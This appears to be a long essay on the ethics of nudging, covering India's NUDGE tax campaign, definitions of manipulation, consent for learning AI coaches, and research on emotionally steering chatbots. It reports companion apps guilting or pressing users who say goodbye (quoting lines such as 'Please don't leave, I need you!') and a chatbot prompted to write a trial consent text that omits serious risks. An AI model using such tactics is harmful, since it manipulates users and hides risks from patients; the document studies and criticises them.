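When a tax prompt is correct, the taxpayer already owes the money, so justifying the prompt doesn't require a carbon price or an estimate of harm. India's Central Board of Direct Taxes (CBDT) runs a programme called NUDGE, short for "Non-intrusive Usage of Data to Guide and Enable". It uses data analysis to find tax returns that look wrong, then texts and emails the taxpayers.

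The first campaign began in November 2024 and used foreign authorities' reports of assets that taxpayers hadn't declared in India. CBDT reports that 24,678 taxpayers reviewed their returns and disclosed foreign assets worth 292 billion rupees. The Income Tax Department's *Initiative to encourage taxpayers to voluntarily review deduction exemption claims* (2025) describes a later campaign about doubtful deductions, including deductions for apparently bogus donations to political parties.

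The programme prompted 12.5 million revised or updated returns and 94.94 billion rupees of additional tax over two financial years, according to a minister's reply to parliament reported in The Pioneer's *CBDT's NUDGE campaign yields Rs 9,494 Cr in additional tax* (2026). That averages about 7,600 rupees per return. But the reply includes no comparison group, and some people would have corrected their returns without a message. CBDT's count for the first campaign also includes taxpayers it hadn't contacted, who may have heard about the campaign from others or acted for unrelated reasons.

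Despite its name, the programme is partly a warning. News On AIR's *CBDT Launches ‘NUDGE’ Campaign Urging Taxpayers to Review and Revise Returns* (2025) reports that CBDT advised taxpayers to revise their returns "to avoid penal consequences". The message doesn't change the penalty, but it tells taxpayers that the department has noticed their returns. A perfectly rational agent would respond to that information, so the message isn't purely a nudge.

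An accurate warning helps someone who owes tax, because she can correct her return before facing a penalty. But it may also lead an honest taxpayer to give up a valid claim to avoid trouble. Outlook Money's *NUDGE campaign adds Rs 8,800 crore in tax collection over 2 years* reports that people withdrew refund claims worth 17.5 billion rupees after such warnings. The total doesn't separate false claims from valid ones, so the tax department shouldn't count all of it as a success.

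The same problem can affect the department's messages to accountants. In October 2026 it contacted 12,000 tax professionals who had filed fewer than half as many audit reports as in the previous year, according to Business Standard's *CBDT nudges 12,000 tax professionals to file audit reports by October 21* (2026). Some may have been late, while others may have lost clients.

### Who chooses the goal, and who can object?

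Borenstein and Arkin ask who has the moral authority to decide which social causes are worthwhile. For taxes, the answer is fairly good because an elected parliament makes the law and can question the minister about how the department enforces it. For green routes, a company decided how much longer a driver's trip could be to save a given amount of fuel.

Drivers are free to pick another route or another app, as Google could point out. That freedom protects each driver but gives her no say over the trade-off. It also doesn't help people who live on the streets where the app sends the traffic.

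In *The Power to Nudge* (2017), the philosopher Andreas Schmidt addresses the worry that nudging lets some people impose their will on others, even if every option stays open. He argues that governments can avoid this if their nudges are suitably transparent and citizens can control them democratically. He adds that public nudges may even reduce the problem by containing the power of private companies to nudge people in ways nobody controls.

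For an AI system, democratic control has to cover both the goal and the settings that produce the nudges. In the routing example, these settings include the price of carbon, the value of a driver's time and the longest delay the app may recommend. An elected body could approve the settings or appoint a regulator to do so, and the operator could publish them with the results. This would partly answer Koralus's objection to personalised nudges, because people who get different nudges could still contest the rule that produces them.

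A vote doesn't make every goal acceptable, though. A majority could approve prompts that discourage a minority from joining lawful protests, and those prompts would still be wrong.

The insurer behind the walking coach might also claim to serve society, because inactive customers raise everyone's premiums. If it keeps the money it saves on claims, the coach mainly serves the insurer. If it uses all of that money to lower premiums, its other customers gain, and the harm-to-others argument has some force. But the insurer still chose the step target alone. It could let customers vote on the target and on how to share the savings, and it should let those who disagree opt out.

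### Do nudges displace stronger policies?

Even a popular nudge may do harm if it makes people less willing to support something more effective. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). In six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, introducing a nudge that made green energy the default reduced support for a carbon tax. The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. Telling people how small the nudge's impact would be was one way to remove this effect, and it didn't reduce support for the nudge. The experiments measured stated support, which may differ from how people vote after a long public debate.

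Nick Chater and Loewenstein broaden the criticism in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). They distinguish policies that try to change individual behaviour within the existing system from those that change the system itself, such as taxes and regulation. In their view, the individual approach has produced disappointing results and drawn attention away from systemic reform. They also argue that companies promote it because it makes social problems look like the fault of individuals.

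Sunstein agrees that a nudge isn't the best remedy for pollution. He prefers a corrective tax or a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute, and he wants choice engines to work alongside them. He cites an estimate that fuel-economy standards are at least six to fourteen times less cost-effective than a fuel tax for the same reduction in petrol use. Stronger policies can therefore differ greatly in cost-effectiveness, so the choice among them still matters after nudges are rejected.

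The routing example shows how a tax and a nudge can complement each other. If a carbon tax of $200 a tonne raises the price of fuel by the full amount, the greener route saves the driver 13 cents instead of 9. She now benefits from taking it if it adds less than 23 seconds to her trip, so the app no longer has to recommend routes that benefit others but leave her worse off. The tax also gives her a reason to drive less or buy a more efficient car, which a route suggestion doesn't. The app remains useful because she can't work out the fuel use of each route herself.

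Operators can reduce the risk of displacement by reporting the size of their effect next to the size of the problem. Google compares the estimated emissions savings from green routing for 2025 to taking roughly 700,000 petrol cars off the road for a year. The world has more than a billion cars, so even if the estimate is right, green routing leaves nearly all of their emissions for other policies to reduce.

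## What consent and autonomy require

A nudge can have a good purpose and still wrong the person it steers. The insurer's coach might move a customer towards a goal she chose herself, but by a method she would resent if she knew about it. Critics usually object that such nudges threaten autonomy, and operators usually reply that the user agreed to them. Assessing these claims requires knowing what autonomy means and exactly what the user agreed to.

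### Three things called autonomy

Autonomy can simply mean having options. By this measure nearly every nudge is harmless, since a nudge by definition leaves the options in place.

Autonomy can also mean deciding for one's own reasons. Fritzen (2023), in *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, separates this from freedom of choice and defines it as the capacity to set, revise and pursue one's own goals. A person needn't have examined every motive she acts on, but she must be able to ask whether she accepts it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, distinguish competence from authenticity. Competence is the ability to think a choice through and act on the result, while authenticity requires that a person would stand behind her motives if she reflected on them.

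Finally, autonomy can mean not being under someone else's unchecked power. A tenant without a lease lacks this kind of autonomy even if her landlord never bothers her. This idea is behind Schmidt's demand for democratic control of public nudges.

The coach can respect one kind of autonomy and not another. The customer keeps her options if she can delete a walk from her calendar, but the coach bypasses her reasoning if it has learned to book walks on evenings when she is too tired to object. Even if it sends only messages she welcomes, she remains in the insurer's power as long as the insurer can change the coach's goal without asking her. Being able to delete walks doesn't protect her from this, but a contract requiring her agreement to any new goal would.

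Some of the disagreement about AI nudging comes from using "autonomy" in different senses. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of his book on manipulation, Sunstein (2025) writes that choice engines can preserve autonomy while helping consumers overcome their biases. Fritzen argues that AI nudging is more likely than ordinary nudging to impair autonomy, because it is more likely to manipulate and infantilise people. Sunstein's defence relies largely on the user's freedom to decline. Fritzen sets that freedom aside to examine how people reach their decisions, so both could be right.

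### What makes an influence manipulative

Suppose the coach sends the customer a reminder at 12:25: "You're free until one. Would you like to take your walk now?" On another day it sends a guilt message: "You skipped our walk again. I was counting on you." Most people would probably call only the guilt message manipulative, but it is hard to define manipulation in a way that explains why.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone decides, and the target isn't aware of this and couldn't easily become aware of it. A guilt trip is hard to miss, so they accept that openly guilting someone is, strictly speaking, a failed attempt to manipulate her, because she can now take the tactic into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) counts this against the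 definition, since guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation.

The definition works better for AI than for people. The customer can tell that the coach sounds disappointed, but she can't tell that it chose this tone because, of the several it tried on her over a month, this was the one that got her off the sofa.

Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis, so it misses both of the coach's messages. If it covers every influence that isn't rational, then graphic warnings about texting while driving count as manipulation, and so does even dressing up for a job interview. Wilkinson's refinement, which Michaelsen (2024) summarises in *Transparency and nudging*, focuses on interference with conscious decision-making and a lack of respect for people's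 capacity to deliberate.

In Robert Noggle's more precise version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. The customer owes nobody a walk, so guilt doesn't fit. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects accounts like Noggle's but grants that they avoid counterexamples that undermined the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts. Accounts like Noggle's do less well with nagging, which can wear a person down without any false belief or misplaced emotion. Accounts based on pressure cover nagging because they treat manipulation as making refusal burdensome without going as far as coercion.

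In earlier work, Sunstein called an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. His 2025 book proposes a right against manipulation and applies it to AI, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", meaning obstacles deliberately added to discourage a choice.

| Account | Is the reminder manipulative? | Is the guilt message manipulative? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, unless its timing secretly exploits her tiredness | Not for its tone, but possibly for how the coach selected it |
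| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, Wilkinson's refinement | No | Probably |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | No | Yes |
| Pressure | Only if the coach keeps repeating it | Yes, mildly |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | Probably |

Noggle's account comes closest to explaining the ordinary verdict, and the hidden-influence account is useful for examining how the system chose the message. An operator should probably check each message against both accounts, and check a series of messages for pressure.

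Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with intentions. An AI coach that learned its tone from rewards may have no intentions, and its engineers may never have thought of using guilt. The insurer becomes responsible, at the latest, when its staff see in the logs that guilt works and let the coach keep using it. Before then, the insurer is negligent if its staff don't check the logs.

Defenders of nudging often reply that some influence is unavoidable, as with Carolyn's cafeteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The coach likewise has to use some tone, but this doesn't justify choosing the one that best exploits her.

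It is less clear how much damage manipulation does. Susser and colleagues argue that it harms a person even when it leads her to her own goals, because it keeps her from understanding why she acts as she does. They imagine someone who suddenly loses a lifelong bad habit and is pleased, but also confused and suspicious. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence of it. That seems right about the customer's general ability to run her life, which one guilt message is very unlikely to destroy. But she can still object to the message itself without evidence of long-term effects.

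### Disclosing the policy or the nudge

If hiding an influence is part of what makes it wrong, an operator might fix the problem by disclosing the influence. The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Type transparency means disclosing a general policy of nudging, for instance on the insurer's website. Token transparency means that people can recognise each nudge when they meet it. Bovens requires only that a sufficiently attentive person could do so, not that everyone does.

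Personalisation makes such attention much less useful. Everyone in a canteen can see where the fruit is, and a regular customer may notice that it has moved. The coach's customer sees only her own message, not the ones other customers got or the ones the coach rejected, so she has nothing to compare it with. The coach may also have changed tactics since she last worked out what it was doing. And if a language model writes each message from scratch, the insurer has no complete list of nudges to publish.

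Michaelsen suggests that protecting autonomy requires people to know at least that a nudge is present and what its aim is. The coach could attach a short explanation to each message: "You're getting this now because you often walk after lunchtime messages. Your insurer pays for this coach and wants you to reach 7,000 steps." The software should take the explanation from its logs instead of prompting the language model for one.

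Writing such explanations is also a good way for the insurer to test whether it should send a message. The explanation for the guilt message would have to be something like "Worded as disappointment because you give in to it". If the insurer would be embarrassed to show this explanation, it shouldn't send the message.

### Does disclosure weaken a nudge?

Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark", which would give operators a reason to keep quiet about them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical instructions for end-of-life medical care. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, with an average age of about 50. Each filled in a form on which the preselected answers favoured either comfort or prolonging life. Some learned about the defaults before filling it in and others afterwards.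 Everyone then chose again on a form without defaults.

The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| When they chose | With comfort as the default | With prolonging life as the default | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
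| Again, on a blank form, after learning of the default late | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the defaults' effect survived the warning, but the warning reduced it by more than two-fifths. The warning was unusually strong because it told people that others had received the opposite default, which removed any hint that the default was a recommendation. The defaults did not affect people's broader choice between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at a longer life. More than three-quarters chose comfort in every condition, probably because they already knew what they wanted.

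Most later experiments found that disclosing a nudge did not weaken it. Michaelsen's review mentions one clear exception among defaults with real stakes, in which disclosure reduced the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus from 62 to 50 percent. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues combined 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025). Transparent nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23).

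This small advantage may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias moved the estimate slightly below zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group without any nudge. About 88 percent of the results concerned defaults, and only two came from field experiments. An operator can therefore learn little from them about a coach that keeps adapting its messages.

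Many participants also didn't understand the disclosures. Michaelsen reports several studies in which about half the participants or fewer correctly answered simple questions about the nudge. The researchers usually did the nudging themselves, often towards a favour such as answering extra questions without pay. Participants who depend on them for approval and payment may have read the disclosure as a request.

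The evidence gives operators little excuse for secrecy, but it should also worry anyone who relies on disclosure to protect people. If a nudge works equally well after disclosure, people may have agreed with it or may not have taken in the notice, and their choices alone don't show which. Operators still have a practical reason to disclose early. In some experiments, people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they learned about it only afterwards, whereas advance disclosure generally didn't have this effect.

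### What the customer agrees to

Consent gives the customer a say in what is happening, whereas disclosure only informs her of it. The insurer could ask for consent in several ways, but the consent it gets from any of them is incomplete once the coach starts to learn.

Terms of service are the weakest form of consent. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, an article on using language models in medical consent, notes that users habitually click through such agreements without careful thought. A clause that allows the insurer to "personalise your experience" formally covers every future tactic, but the user can't have had any of them in mind. Operators also can't count on users to keep watch. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 829 people in four countries choose between AI systems with different ethical features. The largest group, 47 percent, showed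 no specific preference for any ethical principle except responsibility. The researchers infer that these people leave such matters to regulators. The choices don't quite prove this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat silence as approval.

With *opt-in by purpose*, she agrees to each aim separately. She might say yes to walking reminders and no to offers from the insurer's partners. This prevents the insurer from adding new aims without asking her, but it doesn't limit the methods. Suppose she mentions her daughter in January so the coach will keep her evenings free. By March the coach has learned that she walks more often when a message mentions how much her daughter needs a healthy mother. The purpose is still walking, so her consent technically covers a tactic she would probably have refused.

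*Standing consent with reminders* lasts until she withdraws it, and the coach asks every few months whether she wants to continue. A summary of new tactics would let her catch the messages about her daughter, but only after she had received them for weeks. She may also start to approve the reminders without reading them, and the coach could learn which wording gets her to renew. Instead of asking on set dates, it would be better to require the coach to ask before it first uses a new kind of data, emotional tone or time of day.

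*Advance commitment* goes further, because she agrees now to steering that she expects to resist later. In the Save More Tomorrow programme, workers commit in advance to saving a larger share of their income as their pay rises. The customer could tell the coach on Sunday to keep pressing her on Thursday, whatever she says then. People who know their own weaknesses have good reason to want this. But it is the most dangerous form to combine with a system that learns, because the system could try tactics she never imagined at a time when her objections don't count. She may also have a good reason to refuse on Thursday, such as a fever. Such a commitment should therefore restrict the coach to messages she has already seen and expire after a few weeks. The coach should also stop if she repeats her refusal after a short delay.

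Whichever form the insurer uses, it should ask her to approve the data and methods as well as the purpose, and ask again before going beyond what she approved. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggests that a list of banned tactics isn't enough. Limits on data are easier to enforce, because the software that selects messages can't use what she said about her daughter against her if it never receives it.

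### Children and others who cannot consent

If the insurer extended the coach to a family plan, the customer's nine-year-old daughter could tap "I agree" without being able to weigh what a year of tailored messages might do to her. IEEE's 2017 draft recommends extra protection for children. It also recommends training parents, nurses and social workers to detect AI's influence on people in their care, and keeping it possible to shut down a harmful system.

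A parent can give permission for a child, but it carries less weight than the child's own consent. It can cover what is good for the girl, such as a reminder to put on a bicycle helmet, but not the insurer's interest in her habits as a future customer, because the parent has no right to give that away. The girl should also have a say. If she dislikes the messages, the coach should stop sending them even if her mother has agreed to them, unless they help with something she needs, such as taking medicine.

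Parents' permission is even less adequate when the system learns which tactics work, because by experimenting on a child it may discover weaknesses that neither she nor her parents know about. Susser and colleagues recall that in 2017 a newspaper exposed internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this information to target ads at teenagers, but it didn't deny that it could. For children, the coach should therefore use a fixed set of messages that adults have reviewed, without learning which tactics work on them.

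Adults can also be unable to consent, permanently or temporarily, and distress can make even a clear yes unreliable. Someone with early dementia can still state which reminders she wants and who should decide for her later. As her condition progresses, the person she chose should follow her earlier wishes but end any nudge that visibly upsets her.

### When a chatbot recruits for a clinical trial

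The way an operator asks for consent can itself be a nudge. This matters most in medical research, where consent protects people from serious harm. TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* (2026) describes a study in which Rudra and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to write three consent texts for a phase I cancer trial, which tests a new drug in people for the first time. One prompt was standard, one demanded strict neutrality and one asked for a subtle nudge towards taking part.

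The nudged text emphasised the intensive monitoring of patients, the reversibility of effects and the value of contributing to science. It omitted serious risks that were included in the other two texts, such as bleeding and QT prolongation, a change in the heart's electrical activity that can lead to dangerous rhythms. The researchers attribute the tilt to small shifts in language, but leaving out a risk of bleeding changes the substance of the text, not just the tone. A patient could read it carefully, find nothing false and still not know what she was agreeing to. By Susser and colleagues' definition, she would be the target of hidden influence.

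The study is small and exploratory. It compared three texts from one model and didn't measure whether more patients would enrol. The model wrote the tilted version because the researchers asked for a nudge, so the study doesn't show that chatbots mislead patients without being asked. But it shows that a recruiter could get a tilted text with a single instruction.

There are good reasons to use language models for this work. The MRCT Center's *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool* (2026) points out that consent forms are long, demanding and written above most participants' reading level. *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, a study of rewriting trial information to foster participation, cites evidence that long or complex explanations increase older adults' concerns about joining. A clearer text may raise enrolment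 honestly by removing needless fears. But a text that hides risks also raises enrolment, so a hospital can't use enrolment figures to judge whether an explanation is good. It should instead test whether patients can name the main risks after reading.

Rudra and colleagues propose five safeguards:

1. Make neutrality the default way of communicating.
2. Set formal rules for prompts and prohibit wording designed to recruit.
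3. Have independent reviewers examine how developers tune the model.
4. Keep the process transparent and open to audit, with ethics committees documenting prompts, outputs and safeguards.
5. Map out explicitly which interventions are permissible.

The ban on recruitment-oriented prompts is the easiest to enforce, and it would have prevented the nudged text. Neutrality is harder to define. People are more likely to choose an operation when told that its survival rate is 90 percent than when told that its death rate is 10 percent, and a text that gives both figures must still put one first. Reviewing the model's tuning matters because a developer could reward enrolment during training and then use a neutral prompt. Audits also have to cover conversations. An ethics committee can approve a leaflet once, but a chatbot may answer a patient's question about bleeding in words that nobody has reviewed.

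The insurer should apply the same rules to its own request for consent. If the coach writes that request and learns from how many customers accept, it will become good at getting them to agree. The insurer should have people write the request, keep the wording fixed and make "No thanks" as prominent as "Yes".

### Deceiving people for their own good

IEEE's draft even calls deception generally acceptable if it serves the person being deceived rather than the machine, and gives search and rescue, elder care and child care as examples. The draft requires the designer to justify the deception, an outside authority to approve the justification, and the user to opt in and know in which contexts the system may deceive her.

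The examples don't fit the conditions well. A robot that finds a man trapped under rubble might tell him that help is five minutes away, when it is an hour away, to keep him from moving. He never opted in. A small child can't opt in, and a person with advanced dementia could only have done so earlier. If the robot's lie is justified, it is because the man is in danger. Susser and colleagues allow an exception when manipulation is the only way to save a life, but they expect such cases to be rare.

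Opting in makes more sense for competent adults. A woman might ask her husband to set the kitchen clock a few minutes fast so that she leaves on time. She knows what the deception is about and roughly how large it can be, and she can check her phone for the true time. A permission such as "You may mislead me when it helps me" doesn't limit the subject or size of the deception, or ensure that she can check the truth.

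Suppose the customer has given the coach that permission, and it shows her 6,500 steps when she has walked 5,000, to get her to walk 7,000. She can no longer trust any figure in the app, including those she would use to decide whether to rest her knee or to judge whether the coach has helped her. The insurer, as operator, also gains if she walks further, but the draft contrasts only the user's benefit with the machine's. If she finds exact counts discouraging, the coach can hide them and show the true figure whenever she asks.

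## Steering through emotion

Affective steering means influencing behaviour by detecting, displaying or provoking emotion. Chatbots are well placed to do it because people tell them how they feel, and a learning system can find out which emotions are most effective at changing behaviour. A customer who doubts an AI fitness coach's step count can check it against another device, but she has no similar way to check the coach's disappointed tone.

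### Three routes

A system can detect a feeling and time a message to it. The coach might estimate from the customer's typing, or from a remark about an awful day, that she is low, and suggest a walk then because she tends to agree when she is low. The message itself may have no emotional content. Whether or not software can recognise emotions accurately, a learning system may not need to. It can exploit her loneliness just by gradually shifting its messages to the late hour when she most often says yes.

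A system can also display a feeling, as when the coach sounds pleased after a walk and hurt after a missed one. Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance rather than help with tasks, sometimes claim to have feelings. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes several replies from November 2026 to the question "Are you human?" An Oscar Wilde character on Character.ai claimed to be human and to feel pain and joy, which most users would presumably take as play-acting. A chatbot on the service Nastia admitted to being "not quite human" but claimed to feel "very much alive in here". This claim is harder to dismiss as play-acting because the rest of the answer was candid.

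The slowest method is to build an attachment that makes users more likely to follow later requests. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who came to depend on a chatbot for advice after it had repeatedly supported them. A recommendation then needs no emotional wording, so someone who reads only that message will find nothing wrong with it. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) objects for a related reason to the spread of advertising in companion apps, where users expect intimacy and trust.

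### Facebook's experiment with moods

In the best-known experiment on emotional steering, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012 without telling them. For some users, it left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, some that contained negative words. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Removing negative posts had the opposite effect.

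These effects are tiny, and counting words is a crude way to measure mood. The dispute was mostly about consent. The researchers held that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy, the kind of agreement people accept without reading. The journal later published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Defenders replied that Facebook constantly changed its feed for business reasons without asking users, so criticising only the published experiment would encourage companies to keep their results secret. That is a fair point about incentives, but it supports asking for consent to business changes as well as experiments.

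### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Facebook could only rearrange what friends had written, whereas a companion app writes its own messages and can react when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in between 11 and 23 percent of conversations across three sets of chatbot conversations, and did so more often in longer ones. An app can therefore detect that some users are about to leave from their goodbyes, which come disproportionately from the most engaged users.

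The team then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics (some replies used more than one):

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34 percent of manipulative replies)
- implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot (21 percent)
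- pressing the user for an answer (20 percent)
- hinting at something that the user will miss (16 percent)
- describing restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13 percent)
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3 percent)

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59 percent of farewells, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.ai to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent. The average for these five is 37.4 percent, revised from 43 percent in an earlier version of the paper.

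The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to 31 percent. Flourish focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose. A companion app can evidently operate without these tactics, but from one example we can't tell whether its purpose, its finances or its software made the difference. The audit also doesn't establish whether anyone at the other companies planned the manipulative replies or their models learned them in training.

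Three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults tested how the replies affect users. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or with one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

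| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time in the chat | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Something to miss: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
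| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Hurt: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues put the largest effect at up to 14 times more messages after the goodbye. The multiple is so high partly because people hardly ever wrote again after a neutral reply. The hint of a secret added about three messages and 82 seconds to the chat. That is little for one evening, but an app can repeat the hint at every goodbye. The 14-fold figure also comes from the only one of the three experiments whose sample the researchers don't describe as nationally representative. In a representative sample of 1,160 people, the same hint again prolonged the chat. It worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so these apps don't need a long relationship with someone to delay their leaving.

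### Why people stayed, and what it cost the company

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. The hint of a secret increased engagement by making people curious. With all five tactics, anger also led people to write more but not to stay longer, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written back. In three-quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent of the participants were polite about it. One answered the chatbot's pleas with "You have been more than enough".

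The evidence about what caused the effects is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which participants reported afterwards. Guilt might well matter more with a companion that someone has used for two years than with one they started using 15 minutes earlier.

The needy and coercive replies are risky for the company because they made people more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think that the company deserved a lawsuit. Hinting at a secret did not detectably increase any of these, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Participants were reporting what they would do about a fictional app, and real cancellations could look different. But if the pattern holds, companies have little commercial reason to give up hinting at a secret, which is the tactic that works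 best.

### What attachment does over a month

Attachment takes longer to study and is no longer limited to specialised apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33 percent of a representative sample of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

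On November 24, 2026, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, published a discussion paper on the subject, *Artificial Intimacy*. The accompanying news release, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 9 percent of users aged 8 to 17 have used one for company or for someone to talk to. This Ofcom figure is lower than the one for adults in Kirk's study, but that study asked a much broader question. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) points out that a child may start with a homework question and end up telling the chatbot about a problem with a friend. A child can therefore come to use a chatbot as a companion without having decided to.

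Kirk and colleagues studied how a chatbot's warmth affects people over time. They controlled the warmth with a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. The altered state is *h* + λ*v*, where *h* is the model's internal state and *v* is the vector. A λ of 1 produces the warmest version, 0 leaves the model unchanged and −1 produces the coldest. Written instructions would have been easier to create, but participants might have overridden them during a chat.

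The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. They talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about British politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
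|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful | No real difference (0.2 points) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

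Participants grew more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less appealing. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, while their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues call this a decoupling of wanting from liking. It appeared in 23 percent of participants, who liked the AI less over time but grew sadder to leave it.

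Warmth made this pattern more common. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed it, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When the warm version also discussed personal matters, there was one more case for every 11 people, or about 9 points. If the 1-in-23 increase also held for the walking coach, giving 46,000 customers a warm coach instead of a cold one would produce about 2,000 more cases. The customer number is invented, and applying the result to the coach is a bold extrapolation.

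Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth (a λ of about 0.5), and the warmest version put people off. An operator can therefore create more attachment with a moderately friendly chatbot than with a gushing one. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of 0.28.

The trial did not show that warm chatbots damage health. The 95 percent interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over the month was very small. People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, because the political conversations seemed to improve emotional health. That inference depends on a comparison with 1,506 people who had only one session, and participants were not randomly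 assigned between the two studies. The trial also lasted only four weeks, and averages can hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

Other evidence is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which is a good reason not to treat every attachment to a chatbot as an addiction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the 1,182 users returned for the second survey, and some people may have turned to the chatbot because their friendships were already failing.

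*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarises earlier research in which AI companions relieved loneliness for a while, but continued use could deepen users' disconnection from other people. In Kirk's trial, participants' mood also improved briefly, but the improvement shrank over the weeks. These studies better support the claim that warmth creates attachment without lasting benefit than the claim that it makes most people worse off.

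### Does emotion bypass reason?

Emotional influence is harder to resist than facts in some ways, though that doesn't necessarily mean a system should steer people only with facts. A customer who reads that walking lowers blood pressure can look it up, but a feeling comes before she has checked anything and can remain after she finds nothing to justify it. Many of the participants who chatted with Jessie took care not to offend it, even though they knew it was software. How strongly a person feels also depends on things that have no bearing on whether the feeling is justified, such as how vivid a picture is.

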